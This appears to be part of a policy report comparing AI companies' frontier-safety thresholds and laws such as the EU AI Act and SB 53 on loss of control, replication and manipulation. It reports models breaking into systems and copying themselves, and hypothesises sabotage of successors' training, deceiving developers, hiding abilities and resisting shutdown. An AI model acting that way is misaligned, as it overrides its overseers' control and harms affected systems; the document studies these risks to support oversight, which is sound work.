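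Anthropic still promises to delay development as needed in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety and Anthropic's own protections are weaker. The company expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold.

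A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated-research threshold. The November determination relied on future models, so it is unclear whether it triggers these promises. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. The plan for this threshold does not include such a pause, but the policy lets the company pause at any time.

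OpenAI's written rules are stricter. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI said it would halt development at the Critical level until it had worked out what those safeguards should be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that it had not yet worked them out. But according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI also said it might release a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

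After OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if the break-in did not count as Critical under the hacking threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. A possible answer was that the threshold required more severe flaws, such as ones that give an attacker deep control of an operating system. Weeks later OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in a newer model, which led to its August restrictions on Astra.

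Google DeepMind requires an internal body to approve a safety case (a documented argument that a model is safe enough) before any broad release, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. Google DeepMind (2025) also says it applies safeguards before a model reaches a threshold. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas alongside its critical capability levels.

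### Replication, persuasion and resistance to control

Companies now give replication less weight as a threshold, even as models have become better at it. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In 2024 the company made it a "checkpoint" that would only prompt more testing, because it no longer thought the level of replication it had first considered justified those safeguards. The thresholds in its current policy do not include replication. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* lists autonomy as a separate area in Google's 2024 framework, with a threshold for models that could acquire resources and sustain copies of themselves on rented hardware. Google's current framework has no such area. OpenAI made replication a "research" category in 2025, alongside evading safeguards, hiding abilities and preventing shutdown,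 according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

Anthropic's reasoning is defensible, since a weak model that copies itself is mostly a nuisance. But Anthropic made the decision in 2024, before models in experiments broke into machines and installed working copies of themselves. Thresholds for hacking ability cover part of the gap, because a self-copying model that cannot pay for computers has to break into them.

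OpenAI and Google moved in opposite directions on persuasion in 2025. OpenAI's first framework had a Critical level for content that could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest. The company dropped the persuasion category in April 2025 on the grounds that it did not fit its definition of severe harm, a decision Mowshowitz criticises in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Five months later Google added "harmful manipulation". Its definition, quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" where the stakes are high. This is closer to the kind of persuasion that could transfer control, because it includes behaviour. But the definition concerns misuse by people, so it may not cover a model that manipulates officials for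 its own ends.

Anthropic's threshold for misalignment is the closest to prepotence. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly commit sabotage that would "irreversibly" raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model might influence how its successors are trained or tamper with the evidence about their safety.

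Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies on several claims instead of a single test, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm. The company treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. It acknowledges that abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognise tests more often than it believes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, raised the company's estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because incidents during hacking tests had made the company less certain.

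Google's 2025 framework also had misalignment thresholds. They covered models with enough situational awareness and stealth that Google could no longer rule out the models undermining human control.

| Part of prepotence | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research beyond human ability | Replacing its research staff, or doubling the rate of progress | High and Critical levels for self-improvement | Automating a research team, or substantial acceleration |
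| Replication | No current threshold | Research category | No separate threshold since the 2024 version |
| Persuasion | No threshold | Dropped in 2025 | Harmful manipulation |
| Resisting human control | Irreversible sabotage in high-stakes settings | Research categories | Undermining human control |
| A self-sufficient machine economy | Mentions energy and robotics, but does not test for them | No threshold | No threshold |

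### Effects that no single model causes

Each company's thresholds mostly apply to its own models, so they would probably miss a machine economy built from many companies' products. Anthropic's measure of overall progress is a partial exception, since it covers the combined effect of all the AI systems helping with the company's research. Anthropic also promises to discuss competitors' systems if it both concludes that the industry is creating high risk and defends its own work by arguing that it adds little to that risk. Neither provision would show whether automated mines, ports and power stations could run without people.

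People's ability to intervene gets less attention than what models can do. Anthropic's misalignment threshold does depend partly on how much people rely on a system and what it can access, so a model could cross it by being given more important work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures on how well people oversee the company's AI agents and can intervene in what they do. Those figures would cover intervention inside Anthropic, but not a government's ability to stop a system that had spread.

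Anthropic's policy partly covers changes after release. The company publishes risk reports every three to six months on all its public models, and on internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. If capabilities doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizons have, they would more than triple between reports six months apart. No company can add a new safeguard to copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

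### What the law requires

GovAI describes company policies as a foundation for the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the European Commission can fine those that do not. The accompanying code of practice is voluntary, but following it is a way to show compliance. Its four named systemic risks are loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, hacking and harmful manipulation. For loss of control, a company that signs has to:

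- define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its models have not reached;
- test its models for relevant abilities and tendencies, such as self-replication, deception and resistance to having their goals changed;
- decide before release whether the risk is acceptable, with a margin for error, and hold the model back if it is not;
- keep monitoring the model after release and report serious incidents, within five days if a model copies its own weights out of the company's systems.

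Under the code, companies should also consider human oversight and interactions with other AI systems, so it is broader than most company thresholds. But each company still proposes its own risk levels.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not set capability thresholds either. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, which makes some voluntary promises enforceable. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But companies can revise their frameworks if they publish and explain the change. Anthropic also says it handles such legal duties in separate compliance documents, so its more ambitious promises may remain voluntary.

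SB 53 treats a model evading the control of its developer or user as a source of catastrophic risk only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law does not define loss of control more generally. Developers must report a loss of control that causes death or injury, usually within 15 days. They must also report, on the same schedule, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

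These numbers are far below the scale of prepotence, so the law could apply to a dangerous system well before it became prepotent. But the condition that the harm come from a single incident excludes a slow loss of influence over many years. OpenAI's access to the Australian Medicare portal would probably not have required a report either, because it injured nobody and there is no sign that the model deceived OpenAI.

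The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill introduced in September 2025, defines loss of control much more broadly. The definition covers systems that, for example, act against their instructions, change their safety limits without permission, or undermine oversight or shutdown. Several of the incidents of 2026 would meet it. The bill, which is not law, would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems and would forbid companies to deploy them unless they took part in the testing.

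The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed under it to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors could check whether a company follows its own policy, but that would not make the policy's thresholds stricter.

### Training compute as a trigger

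Lawmakers need a way to decide which models to regulate before anyone has tested them. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Risk Evaluation bill all use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training compute. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk.

Compute has real advantages as a trigger. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a model cannot hide it by deliberately failing a test. It also spares small companies, which cannot afford such large training runs. But it measures none of the abilities that might make a system prepotent, and it becomes a worse guide to them as methods improve. If a certain ability takes C₀ operations today and training becomes g times as efficient each year, then after t years it takes:

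C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

If the computation needed to train a model with a given ability falls by a factor of three each year (g = 3), an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. The requirement would fall below the European threshold of 10²⁵ soon afterwards.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Those models may already fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic would still have duties as a company if it had trained even one model above the threshold, but a new developer with equally capable and efficient models might have none. By contrast, training xAI's Grok 4, an older model, took about five times the threshold.

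Lowering the compute threshold would cover more of the capable models, but also more harmless ones, and the law would need to change again as training became more efficient. Compute seems most useful as a first filter, combined with a rule that covers models with dangerous abilities however little compute their developers used, though someone would have to decide which abilities count.

### Where to set the level

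Nobody knows how much ability would make a system impossible to stop, so companies and governments have no agreed danger point on which to base a threshold. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw describes the world's ways of managing AI risk as "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks". In February 2026 Anthropic reported a similar problem with its own tests, saying it had become increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that a model had reached its earlier research threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like.

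Setting a separate threshold for each ability can also misjudge the danger of abilities used together. Suppose a system is dangerous if it can break into a computer and install a copy of itself there at least 25 per cent of the time, and a company sets a threshold of 70 per cent for each step. A model that succeeds at each step 60 per cent of the time would cross neither threshold, but it would complete both steps 36 per cent of the time if they were independent. A model that always broke in but could never install a copy would cross one threshold even though it couldn't replicate. Testing the whole sequence would avoid both errors, but nobody could test every combination of abilities.

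The case for early thresholds rests mainly on time. If an ability doubles every d months and people need L months to prepare safeguards, a warning has to come when the ability is at this fraction of the dangerous level:

w = 1 / 2^(L/d)

If preparation takes a year and the ability doubles every 3.6 months, w is about one tenth. Anthropic once tried to build in such a margin by testing models with a sixfold buffer of effective computing power. If effective computing power grew ninefold a year, as in the company's example, the buffer would have given about ten months' warning, or five months if progress were twice as fast. Anthropic dropped the requirement in 2024 because it did not think the science could support a precise figure.

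Early thresholds also make sense because wrongly restricting a model does less harm than wrongly releasing one. A company that restricts a harmless model loses money and delays some benefits, but it can lift the restriction later. It could not undo the release of a prepotent system, which by definition humanity could not stop. If the catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as the delay, a restriction that would prevent it is worthwhile when the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1 per cent.

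However, developers can rarely show that a risk is below 0.1 per cent, so a rule this cautious might stop nearly every advanced model. It would then not distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, and companies would have a strong reason to weaken or ignore it. Anthropic decided within about a year that its first replication threshold had been too cautious, which supports this worry. Early rules can also commit governments to measures that turn out not to work, but waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

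A sensible compromise is to take more burdensome measures only as the evidence gets stronger. Weak evidence could trigger measures that are easy to carry out and reverse, such as keeping better records, letting outsiders examine a model and rehearsing a shutdown. Stronger evidence could justify limits on a model's access or release, and a company could halt development if it could no longer make a good case that people could stop the system. Anthropic suggests that earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards might be useful for automated research.

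This approach still depends on who judges the evidence. A company that decides for itself whether it has crossed a threshold has a commercial reason to wait for stronger proof, and it can revise the threshold as it gets closer. Outside evaluators would have less reason to delay, but they would need to see the company's forecasts and unreleased models as well as its released systems.
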